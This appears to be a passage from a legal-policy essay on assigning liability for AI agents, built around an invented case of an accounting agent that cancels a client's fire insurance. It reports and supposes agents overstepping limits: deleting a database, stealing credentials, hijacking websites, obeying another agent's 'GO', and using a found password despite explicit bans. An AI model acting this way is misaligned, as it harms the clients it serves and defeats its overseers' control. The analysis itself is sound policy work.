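Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would let the agent plan however it likes but take away its power to carry out certain actions. He points out that institutions often control powerful people this way. A doctor's private reasoning goes unsupervised, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid registration and other evidence. He has built a demonstration version for AI, with software releases and prescriptions as his examples. The Davos payment would go through it like this:

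1. The agent asks a separate program, the hub, for permission to pay the organisers 24,000 francs. The hub gives the request a unique code and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects three confirmations. The organisers confirm the invoice, a bank confirms that they own the account, and Heyneman approves the payment. Each confirmation carries the code, an expiry time and a digital signature that the agent can't forge.
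3. The hub checks the signatures, codes and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses the payment if anything is missing.
4. If everything is in order, the hub makes the payment or gives the agent permission for that payment only. It records the decision so that an auditor can check it later.

Heyneman's approval matters most here because the invoice and the account were presumably genuine, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his system can't tell whether an agent's request matches what its user wants. But if a fraudster had sent a false invoice, Heyneman might have approved it by mistake, and the bank's confirmation would have stopped the payment. The two proposals therefore work better together.

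In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's "GO" as permission to continue. A hub that required signed approvals would have rejected that message, which had no valid signature. But a hub protects people only if the agent can't act without it, and OpenAI's agents were able to steal login credentials.

In the Davos case, the trouble began when the agent promised to pay, before any money moved, so a hub that controlled only the bank account would have acted too late. The hub would also have to control promises, but a promise in an ordinary email is much harder for software to recognise than a bank transfer. An agent could also split 24,000 francs into 48 payments of 500, so any limit should apply to the total.

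### When human approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval can argue that people stop reading when they have to approve everything. Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve 200 actions a day. Spending two minutes on each would take six hours and 40 minutes, leaving little reason to use the agent. The employee could finish in about half an hour by spending ten seconds on each, but would barely be reading them. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirming requests and says researchers still need to test whether the confirmations work.

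A company can blame the employee who clicked "approve" on an AI's request, even if it designed a job that nobody could do properly. A court should therefore ask whether the employee had enough time and information to judge the request, and could refuse it without being punished for the delay.

The best reply is to require individual approval only for irreversible actions, as with agents licensed in stages. If only two of the 200 actions are irreversible, the employee can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in half an hour, while spending limits and spot checks cover the rest. Salfeld-Nebgen also recommends saving his checks for high-stakes actions, because collecting evidence from several sources is slow and expensive.

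Someone has to decide which few actions need an employee's approval, and the choice can depend on the circumstances. A company can usually correct one wrong email, but not 10,000 emails that reveal customers' medical records. To test whether employees are really reviewing the agent's requests, a company can occasionally insert one that they ought to refuse. If employees approve most of these test requests, the company should give them fewer requests to review or take away the agent's power to make such requests.

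## One AI agent's failure under each of the four templates

In this invented case, an American accounting firm gives an AI agent access to its clients' email, bills and bank accounts and tells it to cut the clients' costs. The agent runs on its developer's servers. It has permission to cancel software subscriptions, phone contracts and "similar services", but no technical control stops it from cancelling other things. For three months it works well and saves notes such as "client pleased when we removed unused services". Then the developer updates the model. A week later the agent phones the insurer of one client, a furniture maker, and cancels its fire insurance to save $3,600 a year. The insurer sends its confirmation to an inbox that the agent manages, so nobody sees it. Nineteen days later a fire causes a $400,000 loss, which the policy would have covered in full.

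### How realistic the facts are

AI agents can now phone insurers to shop for policies and switch between them, according to Hinton's *Thirty Seconds Of Your Voice Could Cancel Your Policy* (2026). A firm that deploys such an agent might not know when the developer updates the underlying model, because developers change a model's weights and safety policies without changing the interface that customers connect to (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

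The effect of the saved notes is realistic too. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with notes about the user's private life, such as a habit of picking the cheapest option. These notes worsened 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral notes. Memory software often dropped the context and stored a private preference as a general rule. The researchers searched for the worst cases, so their figures don't measure how often this happens.

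Agents also exceed their permissions. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, in nine seconds. The agent's rules forbade irreversible commands that the user hadn't requested, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026). The hosting company told Live Science that it later restored the data, but an insurance policy can't be restored in the same way once the building has burned down.

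### Does the insurer still have to pay?

The furniture maker should first ask its insurer for the money. A cancellation normally binds a customer only if someone with authority made it, and the furniture maker never authorized the firm to change its insurance. But if it had once told the insurer that the firm handled its bills, the insurer could argue that it reasonably relied on that statement. Hinton (2026), in *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?*, put this problem to Jamie Cuffe, whose company sells AI agents to insurers. Cuffe said the answer depends on the facts, the law and the contracts, and that knowing a policy's details doesn't prove a caller may change it.

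If a court treated the cancellation as an agreement, the furniture maker could also try to undo it as a mistake. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), the mistake must concern a basic assumption and seriously hurt the party that made it, and that party must not have accepted the risk. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. An insurer might suspect a mistake when a business drops its only fire cover without replacing it, but many would simply process the request. This example therefore assumes that the cancellation stands.

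### The agent as a product

Product liability would require nothing of the developer before release, although fear of a lawsuit might encourage it to test the update. Under the EU's approval rules, according to Nannini and colleagues, finance and accounting agents are high-risk only if they judge creditworthiness, so this one could go on sale without a conformity assessment. During use, the developer's main duty would be to keep its updates safe.

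After the fire, the furniture maker would sue the developer and try to prove that the update made the agent defective. An expert could rerun the task on both versions with the same saved notes. If the old version cancelled the insurance in none of 200 runs and the new version cancelled it in 30, that would be strong evidence against the update. If the new version cancelled it in only two runs without the notes, the notes mattered too, and the developer could blame the firm for what it let the agent save. The test is possible only if somebody kept the old version and the notes. Yao would let a court hold missing logs against whichever company controlled them.

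Even with this evidence, the furniture maker would probably get nothing from the developer. The agent cost the company an insurance payment but didn't start the fire, so the loss is purely financial. Neither American product law nor the EU's Product Liability Directive would normally cover such a loss for a business. The AI LEAD Act would allow the claim if Congress passed it.

### The agent as a controlled drug

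Under drug-style approval, a regulator would judge the developer's evidence before any firm could use the agent. A two-week trial that began with an empty memory could miss a fault that appears only after three months of notes. The update would need its own review unless an approved plan for changes covered it. Such a plan would help only if it required tests with old notes still in place.

Scheduling would also require the firm to register, keep records and have a licensed accountant authorise each use. The developer would collect reports of harm from all its customers. If three other firms had reported that the updated agent tried to cancel insurance, the regulator could have suspended the agent before it reached the furniture maker's policy.

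After the fire, the regulator could use the trial results, the reports and the firm's records to restrict the agent or fine whoever broke the rules, but the furniture maker would receive none of the money from a fine. Approval can even make it harder to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's full approval process.

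### The agent as a weapon

Weapons law would do little here, because the people using the agent had an honest purpose. Before release, the government would decide whether the underlying model was dangerous enough to need a licence. If it was, an American accounting firm would probably get one. During use, the developer would have to know its customers and look for misuse, but an accounting firm's call to an insurer wouldn't look suspicious. After the fire, investigators would ask who had used the agent and why. The developer and the firm could both show that they had followed the rules, and those rules would give the furniture maker no claim.

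### The agent as a professional

Licensing would put the main duty on the firm, which has agreed to look after its clients' affairs. Before using the agent, the firm would test it on old accounts and replace "similar services" with a list of what the agent may cancel. An accountant would then have to approve each cancellation until the agent had a good record, and this requirement would return after any update. An accountant who saw a request to cancel a client's only fire policy would almost certainly refuse it.

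The head of data analytics at ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says organisations should think of agents in similar terms to employees, with access controls and separation of duties. Under separation of duties, the agent that cancelled a contract should not also have handled the confirmation.

After the fire, the furniture maker would sue the firm for negligence and breach of contract. It would need its agreement with the firm, the agent's instructions and permissions, and evidence of what a careful accountant would have done, but it wouldn't have to explain how the model works. The firm couldn't avoid liability by blaming the software, just as Air Canada couldn't. Companies still try this excuse. Hinton (2026), in *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, describes an airline representative who declined responsibility for a wrong email because "AI sends those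 emails".

The furniture maker would therefore probably win, but a small firm may not have $400,000 and might depend on its professional insurance. Some insurers now exclude every claim involving AI, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May. They also describe a report from the Lloyd's insurance market, according to which an insurer may cover a person's failure to notice an AI system's error but not a fault in the firm's own systems. A firm whose accountant had carelessly approved the cancellation might therefore have better cover than one whose agent acted alone. Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* explains that it is usually written with an intruder in mind, and this agent used access the firm had given it.

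The furniture maker is still better off than if it had run the agent itself, because then it would have had no accountant to sue. Researchers cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* say that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses money. That is slightly too sweeping, since the user could still sue. The professional template fits the original case best because it gives a duty to someone who could have stopped the cancellation and gives the client a realistic claim.

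### (a) A user strips the safeguards to do harm

Suppose instead that the furniture maker's former business partner downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards by fine-tuning and uses it to cancel the insurance out of spite. The accounting firm is not involved. Hinton notes that criminals can make such calls with a cloned voice. One person can also carry out this kind of attack on a large scale. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents* (Satter, 2026) reports that a hacker spent a few thousand dollars breaking into the websites of more than 100 companies.

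The weapon template now fits best, because the harm begins with a hostile user and nobody can recall the weights. Product law fits badly because the user made the dangerous change. The professional template also fits badly, because the user is a stranger who owes the furniture maker no professional service.

But weapons controls would be a poor way to prevent this fraud. Almost any model that can hold a phone conversation could make the call, so a rule strict enough to stop it would restrict nearly all such models. Weapons controls make more sense for rare abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Here the insurer could prevent the harm more cheaply by checking who is calling. That may take time to arrange for AI callers. Hinton cites a finding that only 2.3 per cent of legitimate agent sessions carried a verified signature.

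The furniture maker is more likely to get its money in this version. A stranger's fraudulent cancellation normally doesn't bind the customer, so the insurer would probably still owe $400,000. The furniture maker would need call records or similar evidence that the caller was an impostor.

### (b) 10,000 copies make the same mistake on one day

Now suppose the update causes 10,000 copies of the agent, spread across 3,000 accounting firms, each to cancel a client's fire insurance on the same day. Each firm would see only three or four cancellations and might treat them as isolated mistakes, but the developer could see all of them. The product template, with a power of recall, now fits best because one faulty update caused every cancellation and the developer can reverse it.

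The loss depends on how quickly it does so. If one business in 300 has a serious fire each year, and the developer takes 30 days to find the cancellations and get the policies restored, the expected number of fires is:

10,000 × 1/300 × 30/365 ≈ 2.7

At $400,000 each, the fires would cost about $1.1 million. If nobody noticed the mistake for a year, there would be about 33 fires and $13 million in losses. Releasing the update to 1 per cent of customers first would have limited the mistake to about 100 clients.

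This calculation gives the average loss, but a single disaster could cost much more. A wildfire that destroyed 1,000 of the uninsured businesses would cost $400 million. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the insurance industry could handle a single loss of that size, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations. Clients could therefore be least likely to get their money when many of them have losses at once.

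Payment may also depend on how an insurer counts claims. Suppose the wildfire destroys property belonging to five clients of one firm, and their losses total $2 million. The firm's professional insurance pays up to $1 million per claim after the firm has paid the first $25,000. If the five losses count as one claim, the insurer pays $1 million. If they count as five, it pays $1,875,000, unless the policy has a lower annual limit. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect it to be difficult to decide how many claims there are when an AI tool repeats an error.

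### (c) The agent disobeys everyone

In this version, the developer has trained the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, the firm has forbidden it to handle insurance, and the furniture maker has repeated the ban. The agent finds the owner's password in an old email and cancels the policy anyway.

Agents have done worse without being told to. *OpenAI Agents Hijacked German Website in Previously Undisclosed AI Breakout* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. One of the company's models also hacked an Australian government website, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Health Website* (Mayger and Thomson, 2026). Agents can also fail for a more mundane reason. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it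 began deleting her email. According to ICAEW, she explained that her real inbox was too big, unlike the dummy one she had tested, and that the agent had lost the instruction.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls a system's output or the developer can foresee the harm, and that agents weaken both conditions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) give a good answer on foreseeability in *Law at the Speed of AI*. The law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, and published incidents already show that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions.

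The product template fits this version best. No instruction explains the cancellation, so the most important human decision left is the developer's decision to release an agent that breaks clear rules. California is testing a related argument in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The firm using the agent may share the blame if it relied on a written ban when it could have kept the password out of the agent's reach.

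Yao would have a court decide whether the agent was on a frolic by checking its log for a goal set by a person and a chain of steps from that goal to the harm. The court would also check whether the agent had permission to take the harmful step and whether it took a high-risk step without confirmation. Cancelling the insurance still served the goal of cutting costs, so it would count as an unauthorised method, not a frolic.

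The furniture maker is now less likely to be paid than in the original case. If the firm took every reasonable precaution, the negligence claim fails, and the rule against compensation for financial loss still blocks most product claims. Product law puts the duty on the company best able to prevent the harm, but the furniture maker would go unpaid unless legislators or judges changed the rule on financial loss.

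### (d) The system only gives advice

Finally, suppose the system can't act by itself. It tells an accountant that the fire policy duplicates another one, and the accountant cancels the fire policy. The professional template fits this version even better than the original, because a licensed person made the decision and a court can ask whether a careful accountant would have checked.

Yao thinks the answer should depend partly on what the system showed the accountant. If it linked to the second policy, and that policy covered only theft, the accountant could have found the mistake in two minutes and the firm is negligent. If the system invented the second policy and presented it as a document it had found, the developer deserves some blame for misleading a professional, though the accountant should still have looked further before dropping a client's fire cover. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023),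 a court penalised lawyers who filed invented cases from ChatGPT and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed.

The furniture maker would probably recover its loss from the firm. The firm's insurer is also more likely to pay, since a person missed an AI system's error. Product law becomes less useful because the EU Directive excludes pure information and an American developer could argue that the advice was protected speech. If the accountant merely forwarded the advice and the furniture maker cancelled the policy itself, the firm would still be mainly responsible, unless it had clearly warned that nobody had checked the advice.

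### Which assumptions survive

| Template's assumption | Original case | (a) Hostile user | (b) 10,000 copies | (c) Disobedient agent | (d) Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product:** harm begins with a defect | In part: vague permission also mattered | Fails: user removed the safeguards | Holds: one fault in every copy | Holds: design allowed disobedience | In part: a person chose to act |
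| **Product:** danger is fixed at sale | Fails: update and memory changed it | Fails: user altered it later | In part: fixed at the update instead | Fails: problem arose during the task | Fails: update and memory changed it |
| **Drug:** harm begins with the effect on the user | Fails: agent acted directly | Fails: victim wasn't the user | Fails: agents acted directly | Fails: agent acted directly | In part: advice worked through its reader |
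| **Drug:** danger grows with use or diversion | Holds: memory built up | In part: copies spread, but legally | Fails: every copy changed at once | In part: long tasks can bury instructions | Holds: memory and trust built up |
| **Weapon:** harm begins with a hostile or careless holder | In part: careless, not hostile | Holds: holder was hostile | In part: careless firms, shared cause | Fails: holder forbade the act | In part: careless reliance |
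| **Weapon:** danger spreads with each holder and barely fades | Fails: developer can withdraw the agent | Holds: nobody can recall the copies | Fails: developer can reverse the update | Fails: developer can stop the agent | Fails: developer can withdraw the system |
| **Professional:** harm begins with poor or disloyal judgement | Holds: firm delegated carelessly | Fails: attacker serves no client | In part: many firms, one cause | In part: firm chose the agent but banned the act | Holds: accountant didn't check |
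| **Professional:** danger fades with training and returns as skills lapse | Fails: update undid a good record | Fails: practice helps the attacker | Fails: every record expired together | Fails: past obedience proved little | In part: accountant's skill still counted |

The advice-only system has the least autonomy, the original agent has more, and the disobedient agent has the most. As autonomy rises, it becomes less plausible that harm begins with a professional's judgement and more plausible that it begins with a defect. The assumption that danger is fixed at sale is wrong at every level of autonomy. The drug template's assumption that danger grows with use holds up better than any other assumption about time, although the rest of that template fits agents badly.

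A critic could dispute that growing danger "holds" in the original case. Dabas and colleagues found that even a small share of biased notes could have nearly the full effect, so the effect doesn't always rise steadily with the share. The danger still appeared after release and through use, so the duty to monitor the agent makes sense. But the critic would be right that limiting how many notes an agent may save, as a doctor limits a dose, might achieve little.

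A developer would probably dispute that the defect claim holds for the disobedient agent. Many courts require a claimant to identify a safer design, and there may be none if every company's agents sometimes break rules. However, a safer design doesn't need a perfectly obedient model. The developer could have sold the agent with separate software that blocks changes to insurance until a person confirms them.

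In the same version, the "fails" mark for the spread of danger depends on the agent staying on its developer's servers. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. If a disobedient agent copied itself this way, its developer could no longer be sure of stopping it, and the mark would change to "holds" even though no person had passed on a copy.

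## Using several templates at once

Lawmakers can combine templates. An opioid painkiller, for example, is both a manufactured product and a scheduled drug, and patients can get it legally only through a licensed prescriber. Each body of law covers people the others don't, but also depends on the others working.

### Seat belts and driving licences

American carmakers have had to install seat belts since 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. New York began fining people for not wearing them in 1984, other states followed, and use is now above 90 per cent. The product rule put belts in cars, and rules for drivers and passengers got people to wear them. Similarly, road safety requires both working brakes and trained drivers who stop at red lights.

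*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites cars as something the United States vets before the public gets them, and calls for the same treatment of powerful AI models. The comparison is inaccurate for safety, because carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator tests some of them later and can order recalls. Cars are therefore a precedent for standards backed by recall, but not for approval before sale.

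### How the opioid layers failed together

In the opioid crisis, each layer of oversight relied on another to catch mistakes. When the FDA approved OxyContin in 1995, it accepted a claim on the label that slow absorption was "believed to reduce" the drug's potential for abuse. Purdue used that claim to reassure doctors. Pharmacists relied on the doctors' prescriptions, and distributors relied on the pharmacies' licences. The DEA could limit production, but it set quotas partly from past sales, so overprescribing made larger quotas look necessary. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the quota for oxycodone had grown by more than 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013.

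Eric Eyre of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reported in 2016 that wholesalers had sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people. Licensing failed too. In 2010, 98 of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices were in Florida, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The state then regulated pain clinics and stopped most such dispensing, while police and the DEA raided clinics. Florida's overdose death rate fell by about 17 per cent in two years, which suggests that the layers of control could work when officials used several at once.

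Compensation came last, with companies agreeing to pay more than $50 billion in settlements, mostly after 2020. Even then, the templates conflicted. Two Ohio counties had won $650 million from pharmacy chains by arguing that the chains had created a public nuisance, but in 2024 Ohio's highest court held that the state's product liability statute barred such claims.

A simple calculation shows why shared mistakes matter so much. Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful case in ten. If they fail independently, only one case in 1,000 gets past all three. But suppose that in 5 per cent of cases all three rely on the same false report and miss the harm together. The share that gets through is then:

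0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 per cent

About 50 times as many harms get through, although each safeguard still looks fairly good when tested alone. AI law could repeat this mistake if regulators, application makers and deployers all rely on the same safety report from the developer.

### Dividing the law by layer

Lawmakers could give each layer of an AI system its own main template:

| Layer | Main template | Who has the duty | Main duty |
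|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weapon | Suppliers and governments | Track large clusters and license exports |
| Model weights | Drug approval, with weapon controls for rare abilities | Developer | Produce evidence before release and prevent theft |
| Applications | Product | Company that sells the agent | Design it safely, update it and recall it |
| Consequential actions | Professional | Deployer | Limit permissions and have a person approve irreversible acts |

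The best argument for this division is that it assigns each duty to someone who can still carry it out. Officials can count chips, but weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall, so the evidence on them has to come before release. The seller of an application can test it for a stated purpose, and only the deployer knows what a particular payment or deletion will affect. The division also spares harmless uses from stricter rules. An agent that suggests recipes would face ordinary product law, even if the developer of its underlying model had needed approval.

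Critics can object that dividing responsibility by layer will leave some failures that no one is responsible for. Suppose a developer tests a model without any tools, and another company builds a purchasing agent on it and tests the agent on orders for office supplies. A hospital then connects the agent to its pharmacy. The agent cancels a second insulin order, meant for another ward, as a duplicate, and a patient goes without. The developer and the company that built the agent can both show that they did the tests their layer required. The hospital may have assumed that those tests covered medicines.

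Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring each company to tell the next one what it tested and, more importantly, what it didn't. They could also let the patient claim the full amount from any company at fault, and leave that company to recover the others' shares. The EU's Product Liability Directive does this when several companies are liable for the same damage. That rule doesn't help when every company met its duties, so the law would also need a default. It could reasonably hold whoever last widened the agent's permissions responsible for any harm the other rules don't cover. Small deployers might need insurance to bear that risk, and some would decide not to connect the pharmacy.

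The division is weakest for open-weight models. A criminal who downloads one isn't a seller and won't ask anyone to approve an action, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the controls on chips and weights.

### Who should control a model after sale?

Layers can also contradict each other. The EU Directive holds a maker responsible for keeping a product safe for as long as the maker can update it, but under the weapon template, control should belong to the authorised holder. An army, for example, would be unwise to buy a missile that its manufacturer could switch off.

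This conflict reached a US appeals court in 2026. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted Anthropic to relax those terms. Anthropic refused, and in March the department excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority thought the president and the Secretary of War should decide how to balance the risks, according to Stanciuc's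 *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile actors. The majority replied that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant subversive acts done by deception. The text gives the majority some support, because "maliciously" modifies only one of the verbs. But the dissent's reading is more natural, since few people would list an openly stated contract term alongside sabotage.

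CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, fears that the ruling will make it risky to sell to the government on ordinary commercial terms. Its members have an interest in the question, but the problem they describe is real. In a product liability case, a restriction that stops a model from choosing human targets on its own would count as a safeguard, and leaving it out might be a defect. But the department considered restrictions of this kind a reason not to rely on the product.

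The ruling concerns only what the government buys and doesn't stop Anthropic from controlling models it provides to anyone else. In August a federal judge in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

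American product law already limits contractors' liability for military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a contractor from design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about but the government didn't. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to AI. If the military chooses a model's restrictions and tests each update before installing it, the developer should have to disclose known dangers but shouldn't be liable for the military's choices. This would settle who is responsible once the two sides agree on a sale, but not whether a company may refuse to sell for a purpose it considers wrong.

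### Four American proposals

Current US proposals mix the templates in different ways, and none of the four below had legal force in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it borrows | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Product-style outside assessment; internal supervision | Voluntary | Signed 29 September; first deadlines 31 December |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside testing; power to block a model through a court | None unless enacted | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
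| Sanders and Casar's ban | Weapons bans | Binding if enacted | Introduced in September |
| Senators' liability push | Product liability; criminal law | Damages and prosecution if enacted | Not law |

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January. The auditors may therefore start work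 before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The accord also gives injured people no new legal claim.

Anthropic's draft bill would write outside testing into law, but with weak government powers. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

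The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, goes further. As Sexton describes it, the government would license the auditors, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Anthropic's court requirement would protect companies against another sudden shutdown like Fable's in June, but a hearing could take too long if an agent is already attacking hospitals. Congress could combine the two by allowing a suspension of a few days that lapses unless a court extends it. Sexton complains that even the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide whether a model is safe before its release.

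The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, resembles the ban on chemical weapons. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend, but foreign developers could still continue if only the United States adopted it.

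Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to stop rogue agents. Criminal penalties could deter an executive who regards damages as a business cost, but Paul Ohm told senators that hacking laws can require proof of intent. The proposal also complements the accord, which provides for checks but no remedies.

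### Courts or agencies

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey, two American law professors, show that courts could do a lot with existing law. Judges don't need to know how a model reached a decision, because they can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the product's design was defective. But Abraham and Sharkey reject a single rule for all AI, and would apply negligence to some uses, product liability or strict liability to others, and new legislation where none of these works. The accounting agent example supports their view, since product law suited the faulty update and professional duties suited the careless accountant. Abraham and Sharkey leave open whether courts can manage such a variety of rules for what looks like one subject.

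Courts have trouble with very large harms because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth $500 million to society. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $50 million. Fear of lawsuits alone would not persuade the developer to spend $100 million, but a regulator could require the safeguard.

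*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, partly because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company that studies a danger creates records that claimants can use against it, so it may choose not to study the danger at all. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before harm occurs, but would also improve negligence law. Courts could compensate people for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. That might help a client whose agent used a password without permission.

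Agencies have different weaknesses. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that companies submit voluntarily, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year and worries that a White House could use approval powers for political ends. Some people prefer lawsuits to regulation because of such problems. Marcus (2026) considers this a false choice in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*.

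Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, uses medical products as a model because regulation and lawsuits influence each other in that field. A lawsuit can uncover company documents that lead a regulator to change a rule, and later claimants can rely on the new rule. Her framework favours monitoring after sale over approval before it, according to a review in Jotwell. Monitoring after sale suits agents that stay on a developer's servers much better than published weights.

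Courts are therefore the better choice when an injured person can identify a company able to pay. Agencies should handle cases where the loss could exceed any company's assets or where nobody can undo a release. Congress would have to define which cases go to agencies, since a court can't set up a testing agency.

### Should following the rules protect a company?

American law is inconsistent about whether companies that obey a regulator are still liable when they injure someone. Under a federal statute, meeting car-safety standards doesn't remove liability. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. Makers of fully approved medical devices have strong protection under *Riegel*, but drug makers have less. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court let a musician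 who had lost part of her arm sue over a warning label that the FDA had approved. Michigan gave makers of FDA-approved drugs almost complete protection in 1995, then repealed it in 2023.

Companies have a fair argument for a compliance defence. A jury sees one injured person, while a regulator can also consider everyone who benefits. A developer also can't build one agent that satisfies both a federal rule and dozens of conflicting verdicts.

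But complete protection would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Suppose a rule requires an agent to resist 95 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, and a developer's agent resists 96 per cent. The developer then learns that one of the remaining attacks can empty customers' bank accounts. With complete protection, it would have little legal reason to fix the flaw until the regulator changed the test.

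The EU Directive gives a much narrower defence, which applies only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. American courts could also use a test that Sharkey proposed in *Products Liability Preemption* (2008) and examine whether the agency had actually considered the risk. For an AI agent, a sensible defence would cover only the risk, version and permissions that the regulator examined, and only if the developer had disclosed everything it knew. A developer that updates its agent every few weeks would have to repeat the relevant tests to keep its protection.
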